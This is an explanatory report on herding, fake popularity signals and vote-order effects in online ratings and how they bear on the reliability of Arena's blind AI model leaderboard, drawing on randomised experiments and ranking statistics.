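Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 1,600 and 400, which average 1,000, and the variance is 900. If the two then move to 80 and 100, the group's average and its squared error stay the same, while the average individual squared error falls to 200 and the variance to 100. Whenever estimates converge without moving the group's average, the average individual squared error falls by exactly as much as the variance. *Reply to Farrell* (2011) accepted that individuals could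 do better but described the result as collective tunnel vision. It also pointed out that the students learned how well they had done only after stating their confidence, so success had not given them a reason to feel surer.

The averages that some students saw and copied were also a poor guide, because a few very high guesses inflated them. For the murder question, the simple average of the first estimates was 838, when the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues knew about this problem and judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and came to 174. They showed students the simple average because people understand it.

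*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) called the Zurich result surprising because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that people's estimates improved when they saw statistics or arguments from others. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and attributed much of the disagreement between studies to differences in people's initial estimates. Whether influence helps depends on how those estimates are spread around the truth and on how much of the influence comes from a few people. The Zurich experiment is therefore good evidence that people can come to agree more without becoming more accurate, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

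### Songs and blind battles

Music Lab visitors chose which songs to play, and a song that nobody played could not gain a download, however good it was. In a blind battle, Arena picks both models, so an obscure model gets the same attention as a famous one. Much of the influence of popularity in Music Lab seems to have acted on which songs people tried, so Arena's choosing the models removes a large part of that influence. Arena's voters also see nothing like the download counts shown beside the songs.

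Downloading a song also didn't mean rejecting another, and most visitors never compared the song they took with the 47 others, so a song's total could grow just because more people heard it. But in a battle between models, one model's win is the other's loss. A model that appears in twice as many battles collects more losses as well as more wins, so exposure alone doesn't raise its expected Bradley-Terry score.

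Download counts on Hugging Face are much more like those in Music Lab. Hugging Face users choose from far more models than Music Lab's 48 songs, which gives them more reason to start with whatever is already popular.

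## Does one early rating change the ratings that follow?

A single early vote can raise the final score of a comment or post, but the effect varies a lot between sites. In Music Lab, popularity mainly affected which songs people tried. People rating a comment are already looking at it, so a visible score can affect how they judge it or whether they vote. If the site sorts by score, early votes also affect how many people see the comment.

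### A random first vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran the best-known test, *Social Influence Bias: A Randomized Experiment* (2013), on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments an artificial up-vote and others an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the votes had to be random because a high-scoring comment may keep attracting up-votes just for being good.

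The first person to see a comment after it got an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. Comments with an artificial up-vote also had final scores 25% higher on average. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the site's average score as 1.9, so the gain was about half a point. These comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

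Artificial down-votes had almost no lasting effect. They made later readers more likely to vote a comment down, but even more likely to vote it up, and the two reactions cancelled out. Aral thinks people are more sceptical of others' negative opinions and correct down-votes that look undeserved. Users were especially quick to correct down-votes on their friends' comments. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive, and asked whether other sites would show the same bias.

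A comment's score can rise because more people vote or because people vote differently. Suppose ten readers vote on a comment, seven up and three down, for a score of 4. If an extra vote draws attention to the comment and 20 people vote in the same proportions, the score doubles to 8 although opinion is the same. If the original ten instead split eight to two, the score rises to 6 because one person voted differently. Muchnik and colleagues followed the same users over time and found signs of both effects. The artificial votes increased turnout and changed the proportion of up-votes within groups of similar users.

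The effect also varied by topic. Positive herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. With seven topics, some of this variation could be chance, and the researchers had no firm explanation for it.

### The same test on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, reported a similar experiment with 93,019 posts on Reddit, a large discussion site where users vote on each other's posts and comments. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and randomly assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added a parallel experiment with 96,486 comments.

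| | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Reddit: posts | Reddit: comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average effect of an up-vote | +25% | +11% | No significant change |
| Average effect of a down-vote | No significant change | −5% | −37% |
| Order of items | Newest first | Mainly by votes | Mainly by votes |

The results for Reddit posts match the finding by Muchnik and colleagues that one random up-vote can raise the final score. An extra up-vote also made a post 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, which very few posts do. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, whatever the program did.

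The comment experiments are the most similar in subject, but their results are almost opposite. Glenski and Weninger point to Reddit's default of showing only the top 200 comments. In a long thread, one down-vote may be enough to hide a new comment from most readers, who then can't offset the vote. On Muchnik's site, a comment kept its place whatever its score. Glenski and Weninger also attribute the gains for posts largely to visibility, because up-voted posts appear higher on the page and most votes on Reddit are up-votes. The Reddit results may therefore be due more to the site's sorting rule than to people copying one another.

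The Reddit comment results are also less reliable than the post results. Each comment had the same chance of being assigned to any of the three groups, but 35,704 received an up-vote and only 28,952 received nothing. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 500, so something else affected which comments were in each group. The groups in the post experiment were nearly equal in size.

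Timing made little difference for posts, where a vote cast an hour after submission still had a clear effect. For comments, an up-vote had less effect the later it was cast, and after an hour the effect was no longer significant.

### A null result among expert reviewers

One large experiment found no sign that reviewers of scientific papers follow whoever speaks first. They spend hours on each judgement, whereas voting on a comment takes a second. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues ran the experiment at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported it in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023). Three or four reviewers scored each paper independently, from 1 to 6, and then discussed it anonymously online.

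The trial used 1,544 papers that seemed to be borderline and had divided their reviewers. For 755 of them, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers in every case so that the two groups would differ only in who spoke first. The reviewers did not learn about the experiment until it was over.

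The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. If reviewers had followed the opening speaker, the first group's rate should have been higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so it includes zero. Discussion narrowed the spread of scores by about a fifth in both groups and moved the average by the same 0.01 points in each, so reviewers converged towards the middle rather than towards the opener.

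Groups of this size give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in acceptance rates. But many reviewers ignored the request. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, so the requests changed the opener for only about 44% of papers. For the overall difference to reach six points, changing the opener would have had to shift acceptance by about 14 points among those papers. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect on decisions, although the confidence interval includes only small effects in the expected direction.

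The evidence on scores is more precise. The openers' initial scores differed by an average of 1.27 points between the groups, but the confidence interval for the effect on all reviewers' scores runs from −0.03 to 0.04.

The trial is weaker evidence about what happens when people see a rating before forming a view. Every reviewer had already committed to a score and could read the other reviews before the discussion opened, so the opener often repeated an opinion the others already knew. Many of the papers may also have been less borderline than they looked. In the preprint of the same paper, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) reported that the senior reviewers who oversaw the discussions later classed only 30% of the trial papers as borderline, compared with 18% of papers outside the trial.

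Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal in a discussion often predicts the group's decision, but in most of them the first speaker had volunteered. The preprint describes a 1992 experiment by Weisband in which speakers chosen at random had much less influence than volunteers. Assertive people may both speak sooner and win more arguments, which would make speaking first look more influential than it is.

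### Why ordinary ratings can't settle the question

Most ratings of films and products come from sites that don't run randomised experiments. Early ratings on these sites would predict later ones even if raters never looked at them, because both depend on how good the film or product is. Suppose every viewer judges alone, and half of all films please 80% of their viewers while the other half please 40%. A film whose first rating is positive is probably one of the better films, so its second rating has a 67% chance of being positive, compared with 50% if the first is negative. This difference could be mistaken for herding.

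Early buyers also differ from later ones. *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2008) argues that this can bias ratings over time, and that people who read the early reviews may not correct for it. For example, devoted fans may buy a fantasy sequel in its first week and give it 4.8 stars on average. Other readers see that rating, buy the book, and give it 3.9. The falling average could look like a backlash against the early praise, even though only the audience has changed. If the early rating did raise the later ones a little, the falling average would hide it.

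Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017), in *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews*, describe a related problem, acquisition bias: people who buy a product mostly expected to like it, so the reviews leave out those who didn't. In an earlier study, Hu and colleagues asked 66 students to rate one music CD. The students' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while most of the Amazon ratings for the same CD were five stars. The researchers took this as evidence that buyers are inclined to like a product from the start. But when Aral asked whether the students had seen the existing ratings, the researchers said they had not. The students had neither chosen to buy the CD nor seen its ratings, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

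The American Marketing Association's *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (2019) describes a study of 44,108 board-game players who rated more than 5,138 games over ten years, giving about two million observations. It concluded that herding exists, but that friends and the wider crowd influence people differently. A companion article, *What Drives the Herd with Online Ratings* (2019), adds that the effect also depends on how experienced the rater is. With about 45 ratings per player, researchers can account for generous players and widely liked games. They have a harder time ruling out that friends agree because they have similar tastes, or that a game's audience changes over the years. The study is useful evidence about which people herd, but the randomised experiments are better evidence that early ratings change later ones.

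### How long a first rating lasts

Recent work has added much theory, but there seems to be no meta-analysis of the experiments. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) gives an extreme example. A product deserves 4.36 stars, but its first rating is 1 and every later rater copies the displayed average, so the average stays at 1.

Real raters presumably mix the displayed average with their own opinion. If each rater gives the average weight *w* and their own opinion weight 1 − *w*, the error from the first rating shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^(1−*w*), where *n* is the number of ratings. The table shows the expected average for the same product.

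| Weight on the displayed average | After 100 ratings | After 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33 | 4.36 |
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| 0.8 | 2.92 | 3.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The early error eventually disappears unless people copy earlier ratings completely, but strong influence can make it last longer than most products stay on sale. *Initial Ratings Shape the Future* (Heinrich, Schiller and Weinfurtner, 2025) points out that some people may instead set themselves apart from earlier raters. In that case, the error fades faster than with no influence.

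Social influence can also distort a rating permanently even when the first rating has no lasting effect. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, study raters who differ in how much weight they give to the displayed average. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers think it deserves five stars and rate it that way. The other half think it deserves one star but move halfway towards the displayed average. The mean of their opinions is 3, but the displayed average settles at about 3.67 whatever rating the first customer gave. Kontalexi and colleagues find that early ratings can have a lasting effect when the weight also depends on the displayed average, because the average may then settle at any of several values.

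Even an accurate average may serve some people badly. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) reports an online experiment on markets where people have different tastes. Showing everyone the same overall rating left average earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour. Delaying the ratings did not restore the lost benefit, but showing people ratings from their own type did.

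### When an early rating matters

Later raters can copy a score only if they know about it. Glenski and Weninger describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of two platforms, one of which hid earlier ratings until the user had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns on that platform, while on the one that showed earlier ratings, new opinions tended to reinforce the old ones. The two platforms may have attracted different users, so the random votes in the study by Muchnik and colleagues are stronger evidence for the same point.

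Sorting by score also lets an early vote influence later ratings by changing a post's position, even among readers who ignore scores. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, also described by Glenski and Weninger, ordering posts by popularity made the outcomes inconsistent because small early differences grew. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people more posts that didn't interest them.

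Herding is probably also weaker when people have other information about quality. *Culling the herd* (2016) tentatively suggests this, based on a randomised experiment on a video-on-demand service where customers paid for films they often already knew something about. The finding fits the wine tasting in the previous section, where fake ratings had little effect once the difference in quality was obvious.

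The evidence that quick judgements are more prone to herding is weaker. Herding appeared in votes on comments but not in expert reviews. However, the reviewers also had more expertise, had written down their own opinions first, and saw no running score. Any of these could explain the difference.

Arena's voters often have to judge quickly between answers of similar quality, but they vote blind and see no score or sorted list to follow.

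## Do visible rankings and model names sway people who judge AI models?

In a blind battle between the model ranked first on Arena and a lesser-known one, a voter who admires the leader can favour it only by recognising which reply it wrote. If the voter's guesses are no better than a coin toss, they help each model equally often, which shrinks the leader's lead instead of protecting it. For example, if one voter in ten relied on such guesses, a model that other voters prefer 64% of the time would win about 62.6% of its battles, and its lead would fall from 100 points to about 90.

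However, the top models' scores are so close that a little recognition would matter. If two models are equally good, but 2% of voters recognise the famous one and vote for it regardless, it wins 51% of the battles between them. This gives it a seven-point lead, the same as the gap between first and second place in Arena's November text ranking.

### How voters might recognise a model

Some people identify models to rig the ranking, but an honest voter may also recognise a model by its style. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a dataset of preferences between descriptions of emotions written by seven systems. A simple program using only word frequencies identified the right system 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Predictions of the recorded preference based only on which systems wrote the two descriptions were almost as accurate as those of an AI judge trained for the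 task, scoring 65.5 against the judge's 66.5 on the same measure. Shuffling the systems' names lowered the first score to 47.3.

Neither result shows that people recognised the systems. The program learned from labelled examples, and some systems may write better descriptions, which people would prefer even without knowing the source. But the text still contains a lot of identifying information when the names are hidden.

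Arena's users also get labelled examples, because Arena shows them the models' names after each vote and lets them vote as often as they like. It is unclear how often ordinary voters can identify the models before seeing the names. Arena could find out by asking a sample of voters to guess the names before it reveals them. If they guessed no better than chance, the top-ranked model's reputation could do little to help it.

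Launch demonstrations might make a new model easier to recognise, because they show people what its replies look like. They also give people a reason to expect good replies. The publicity may also bring a company's fans to the site. Fans who can't recognise the model can't favour it, but they may submit the kinds of prompts featured in the launch, such as coding problems. That could raise the model's score even if everyone judged the replies fairly.

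Voters can't at first favour an unreleased model for its brand, because it appears under a code name. If people online link the code name to a company and describe the model's habits, later voters may know what to look for. Voters see the code name only after voting, so these descriptions can affect their votes only if they can recognise the model by its style.

People might also prefer a familiar style without consciously recognising it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of AI users in the United States, against 25% for Google's Gemini and 7% for Anthropic's Claude. If familiarity swayed votes, OpenAI should therefore benefit most, yet it had no model in the top fifteen of the November text ranking. This suggests that familiarity is unlikely to be a decisive advantage on Arena, although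 Arena's visitors may use different assistants from the general public.

### What a name does to a rating

The most direct test of whether model names sway people would give all raters the same AI answers and show the developers' names to a random half of them. No such experiment with human raters has come to light. The closest study, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), tested the broader labels of AI and human authorship. Its 500 participants rated written advice, some of it by people and some by a language model. Of these participants, 255 saw the advice labelled as written by AI and 245 saw it labelled as written by a person, regardless of who had actually written it.

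People rated advice labelled as AI-written 3.60 on average for quality, compared with 3.91 for advice labelled as human-written, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they preferred the advice the language model actually wrote, rating it 4.05 on average compared with 3.46 for the human advice. The true source affected ratings about twice as much as the label did.

A model name with an effect of that size could reorder the top of Arena's ranking. If the name raised the ratings of one of two equally good answers by a quarter of a standard deviation, that answer would win about 57% of comparisons, assuming ratings are independent and normally distributed. That is a lead of about 51 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November.

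But the experiment gives little reason to expect developers' names to have so large an effect. Both replies in a battle come from AI, so a general distrust of AI would cancel out. Only a difference between the two developers' reputations could sway the vote. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that names shift the scores AI judges give, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that showing names slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own answers.

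Developers' reputations differ among people who haven't tried their products. In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants which ones they trusted most. Among people who knew of an assistant but didn't use it, 41% ranked Claude in their top three, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Claude's users were 35 percentage points more likely than these non-users to rank it in their top three, at 76%, while the gap for ChatGPT was 24 points.

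Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. But the survey's 35-point gap could also arise because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to try it. About 43% of those who knew of Claude had used it in the previous month. If 58% of the people who trusted it became users, and only 23% of the rest did, the gap would be the same even if using Claude had no effect on opinion. Experience and self-selection probably both contribute, and a single survey can't separate them.

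The survey also doesn't measure how names affect votes. Respondents didn't compare two answers, and trust in a provider includes trust in how it handles private information. Someone might not want Google to see their medical records and still prefer a poem by Gemini. The survey does show that many people have opinions about assistants they have never used, which gives Arena a reason to hide names.

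### The missing test of the leaderboard

The main gap in the evidence is whether seeing the public leaderboard changes blind votes. No known study has randomly assigned who sees the leaderboard before voting blind. Comparing voters who have read the leaderboard with voters who haven't would not settle the question, because regular readers may know more about AI, use harder prompts and be better at recognising models.

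Arena could run the experiment itself by showing the table to a random half of new visitors just before their first battle, then comparing how often the two groups voted for the leading models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in those models' win rate from 50% to 51%, it would need about 39,000 battles in each group. Arena's text ranking gained about 15,000 votes a day between April and November 2026, which would add up to the total for both groups in less than a week. The experiment would take longer, because only new visitors' battles between a leading model and a lower-ranked one would count.

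Many new visitors will already have heard which model ranks first, so showing them the table might change little even if reputation matters. Showing false tables would be a stronger test, as it was in Music Lab, but it would deceive users about real companies' products.

Arena has some relevant data from its side-by-side mode, where users can see the model names. Researchers could check whether famous models do better there than in blind battles against the same opponents. The result would only be suggestive, because side-by-side users choose the models and may ask different questions than users in blind battles do.

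### Popularity on Hugging Face and OpenRouter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, note that Hugging Face users can sort search results by likes or downloads, which makes popular models easier to find. They collected data on every public model on February 28, 2026, then excluded recent uploads and models smaller than 300 mebibytes. Of the 967,002 models that remained, only 66,909 (7%) had at least two likes.

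Downloads are concentrated too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025. The site hosted 1.88 million models, but the 2,875 that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Such concentration is not evidence of herding. Good models would attract more users even if nobody could see a count, and many uploads may be experiments that their makers never expected anyone else to use. Wu and colleagues predicted popularity fairly well from features such as a model's size, its number of files and the length of its documentation. Given one model from the most downloaded tenth and one from the bottom 80%, their program gave the popular one the higher score 86% of the time. This suggests that popularity isn't just luck, but it doesn't show that good documentation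 causes it, since developers may write more once a model has users.

Many downloads don't reflect anyone's choice. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its own testing. Old models can keep collecting downloads this way for years. This is path dependence without herding, because the early choice persists in software that nobody has updated. Likes require a person to click, and among the 66,909 models that Wu and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was only 0.36.

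To better capture deliberate use, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and, for their market shares, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell as image generators drew in new developers, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen later gained share. A large early share evidently didn't keep a developer ahead when new kinds of model appeared. The measure is less informative about individual models, since it leaves out the later downloads of those that stay popular for more than a year.

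A high rank on a popularity list also doesn't mean that users have checked what they are downloading. In May 2026, a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter was among Hugging Face's top trending entries and had more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Its makers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The download count doesn't show how many people found the copy through the trending list, how many trusted OpenAI's name, or how many downloads were automatic.

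OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, ranks those models by customer usage. Sustained use is a better sign of satisfaction than a like. But Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter a poor guide to the wider market because its range of models and users is limited and its figures are skewed towards models that developers can't get through another service. There is no experimental evidence here on whether its customers follow the ranking.

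### Do early stars attract later ones?

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lets users star a project to show approval or to find it again later. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a project's early growth in stars helped predict its later popularity. This could be because developers are swayed by the star count, or just because good projects attract users both early and later.

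Fake stars can help tell these explanations apart, because visitors can't easily distinguish them from real ones. If the star count itself attracts people, fake stars should attract them about as well as real ones do. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) followed projects with suspected fake stars month by month. The table shows how many more real stars a project tended to gain after a 1% increase in stars of each kind.

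| When the new real stars arrived | After 1% more real stars | After 1% more fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | +0.36% | +0.07% |
| The month after | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Later months | +0.10% | −0.04% |

Real stars had about five times the effect of fake ones, and the benefit of fake stars was gone after two months. Most of the link between early and later stars therefore seems to come from whatever earned the real stars, such as quality or publicity. The comparison is not exact, because a 1% increase in fake stars may be a very different number of stars from a 1% increase in real ones. Owners may also buy stars in the same month as they advertise, in which case the advertising could explain the brief gain.

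Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, avoided that problem by choosing at random which software packages would receive extra stars on GitHub. They got acquaintances to star 100 of 622 new Python packages, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of those 100. Compared with the untreated packages, the median package gained 19 more stars if only acquaintances starred it and 69 more if it also received bought stars. Over the following five months, neither group had detectably more downloads than the untreated packages. The added stars didn't attract further stars either.

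In a second experiment, Shen and Sood picked 4,814 of 23,916 packages at random and had a script download each one 100 times to raise its download count. The extra downloads did not lead to more downloads by other people. But the counts came from a public log that many developers may never check, so this is a weaker test of visible popularity than the experiment with stars.

On Kickstarter, by contrast, a single random donation had a strong effect. Shen and Sood suggest that developers have stronger reasons to check quality, since a bad package can break their own software. They also point out that Muchnik and colleagues found no herding in votes on IT stories.

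Neither experiment rules out a moderate effect. Only 25 packages received bought stars, and download totals vary enormously. In the second experiment, comparing averages could reliably detect only a rise of about 83% or more. Comparing medians was much more precise, but the median describes the typical package, which few people use.

The experiments also didn't test how popularity affects which projects people find, which may be its most important effect. Shen and Sood deliberately added too few stars to put a package on GitHub's trending page, so they tested only whether a star count persuades people who have already found a project. Music Lab and the Reddit experiment suggest that popularity has less effect through this kind of persuasion than through what people find.

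### Fake stars

Buying stars can make sense even if they don't persuade developers. Start-ups buy them because investors treat stars as a sign that a product is viable, according to reports cited by He and colleagues. Other buyers want to make malware look trustworthy. A web search turns up about a dozen sellers, who usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100.

Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of one another. They found six million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of the stars they examined.

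They then identified 18,617 projects where fake stars made up a substantial share of the total and had arrived in a burst. By January 2025, 90% of these projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. That difference supports the method, although it can't prove that any particular star was fake.

The practice grew quickly in 2024. That July, 16.7% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars in the month had suspected campaigns. Apart from spam and malware, AI was the most common subject among the surviving projects. But few campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending page, which covers five programming languages, and 25 of those were AI projects.

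Fast growth in GitHub stars is poor evidence of cheating on its own. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) looked for unusual stars on software for building AI agents, using warning signs such as new accounts, empty profiles and more than 50 stars in an hour. A popular post or news story can produce the same signs by sending many newcomers to GitHub at once, so the paper calls these stars anomalous rather than fake.

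In the latest large case, the security company JFrog reported on December 1, 2026, that a network of 1,559 GitHub projects was promoting fake game cheats, some of which led to malware. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that the accounts behind the projects had traded about 340,000 stars among themselves, or roughly 200 per project. The accounts dated only from mid-November, so in about two weeks the network produced nearly 6% as many fake stars as He and colleagues found in five and a half years. It also ran 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that directed visitors to the GitHub projects. JFrog did not establish how many people were deceived.

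Popularity counts can also become unreliable without any cheating. *The Software Supply Chain as a Market for Lemons* (Williams, 2026) reviewed 252 web sources and 870 Reddit threads about how developers decide which software to trust. It found that ordinary AI tools, as well as deliberate manipulation, now inflate measures such as download counts and contributor activity. More than half of the web sources gave advice about unreliable signals but described no action anyone had taken to address them.

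## How much can the order of votes, or a handful of them, change the ranking?

The order of the votes makes no difference to Arena's current scores, but it did affect the Elo ratings that Arena used in its first months. The Elo update after a battle is:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the two models' current ratings, and K is a step size the operator chooses.

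Suppose two models start with Elo ratings of 1000 and K is 32. If model A beats model B, A gains 16 points and B loses 16. A's expected result against B is then 0.546, so if A loses their next battle, it drops about 17.5 points to about 998.5. If A instead loses first and then wins, it ends at about 1001.5. Each model has one win in either order, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores.

In Elo, later battles count for more than earlier ones, even over long histories. When a model plays opponents of equal and constant strength, the effect of any one battle on its rating halves after about 15 further battles with K at 32, or about 120 with K at 4. Elo's dependence on order therefore favours recent winners and gives early votes no lasting advantage. *HumorRank* (2026), a ranking of how well models write jokes, calls this late-winner bias.

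The order of votes can change a model's Elo rating by tens of points. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), by Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, compared ratings from a single order of battles with averages over 100 random orders. In one test with K at 16, the strongest of three models scored 1651 in the single order but 1585 on average. With K at 1, the difference was 11 points. In *HumorRank*, where AI judges decided 10,800 matches between nine models, shuffling the matches gave each model's final rating a standard deviation of about 30 points on average. That is close to the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in Arena's November text ranking.

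Each new battle can move the rating by up to K points, no matter how many came before it, so more votes don't solve the problem. Under the same assumptions as above, a rating with K at 32 keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about 50 points. A smaller K makes the rating steadier, but a new model then takes longer to reach its proper place.

### Why Arena changed its method

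In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, explained the change. The group had noticed that the ratings varied considerably and tried to find a suitable K. It then put the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the resulting ratings. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included the instability of the Elo method itself.

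In December 2023, LMSYS switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry. Elo suits chess, where players improve or decline and games are played all over the world. Arena has every vote in one place, and most of its models don't change after release, so it has little reason to give recent battles more weight, as Elo does. The two methods produced almost the same ranking because LMSYS was already averaging Elo ratings over many orderings of the votes. The switch mainly improved the margins of error.

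Arena's older public FAQ still described Elo in January 2026, but Arena had corrected it by September. *SciArena* (2025), a public-vote ranking for questions about scientific literature, also chose Bradley-Terry because Elo can be sensitive to the order of votes.

Bradley-Terry ignores the order of votes because it assumes nothing relevant changes over time. LMSYS found a possible exception when it separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. With that gap, the older version should win 57% of battles between them. People may have preferred the older version. Because it had left Arena after the June update, LMSYS also considered that the visitors might have changed, or that the older version had benefited from never being compared with later models. The group brought it back for direct comparisons, and after 1,000 new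 votes it was still doing well.

The choice of votes to include can also matter. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, according to its changelog. The model's earlier votes therefore had no direct effect on those scores, whichever formula Arena used.

### Why new leaders tend to fall back

A new model's score is noisy even if every vote is honest and the order of votes has no effect. After the roughly 4,600 direct battles mentioned earlier, a 10-point lead, or a 51.4% win rate, has only about a 50% chance of being distinguished from an even match by the usual 95% test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 9,500 battles.

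In practice, new models mostly face opponents other than each other. The table assumes that two new models differ by 10 points in true strength and each play established models of about their own level, and that there are no ties.

| Votes per new model | 95% margin on each score | Chance that the weaker model is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 | 42% |
| 1,000 | ±22 | 26% |
| 3,000 | ±12 | 13% |
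| 10,000 | ±7 | 2% |

Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes keeps out the most extreme scores. A model that had won all of its first ten battles would have no finite Bradley-Terry score, because a higher score would always fit its record better. But at 1,000 votes, the weaker of these two models would still be ahead about a quarter of the time.

University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research that found Bradley-Terry accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model could appear stronger than it should. The researchers got the most consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. With few votes, a newcomer is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, but focusing on whichever newcomer is on top creates a bias, because that model is more likely to have been lucky.

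Suppose ten equally good models each have 1,000 votes. On average, the highest score among them will be about 17 points above their true strength by chance. If every model then gets another 1,000 votes, the early leader's expected excess halves to about 8 points, and it keeps shrinking as votes accumulate. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even if the model and the voters stay the same.

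Models also differ in true strength, so a debut in first place is still good evidence that a model is strong, though weaker evidence that it is the best. The same kind of selection inflates a published score when a developer tests several private variants and releases the one that scored highest.

In September 2025, Arena began marking a score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously before release and had not yet received enough votes since. When Arena corrected its data processing in January 2026, it said that the scores of models with fewer votes might change more.

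### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can depend on very few votes, even when many thousands have been cast. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for a small set whose removal would change the leader. Removing just two of them (0.003%) made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places.

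In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model. One visitor asked how to make Python code installable, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the replies, and it rated the runner-up's clearly better both times. The visitors may have voted carelessly, or they may have had reasons that GPT-5.1's comparison didn't reflect.

Trying every possible pair of votes would mean refitting the ranking about 1.65 billion times. The researchers instead calculated an influence score for each vote, which estimates how much the models' strengths would change without it. In the form that Oyarhoseini and colleagues use, the estimate is

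change in strengths from removing a vote ≈ −H⁻¹x(y − p)

Here *x* records which models met, with 1 for the first model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for the others. The outcome *y* is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is its chance of winning according to the fitted scores. The matrix *H* measures how much information all the votes provide about the models' strengths. A vote has less effect when many others involve the same models.

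The term *y* − *p* measures how surprising the result was. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, the term is 0.05 for a win and −0.95 for a loss. Removing the loss therefore changes the model's score 19 times as much as removing the win, which is why the search picked out defeats by much weaker models.

The search for votes that could change the leader has four steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
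2. Calculate how much removing each vote would narrow the gap between the leader and a close rival.
3. Remove the votes with the largest effect in that direction.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

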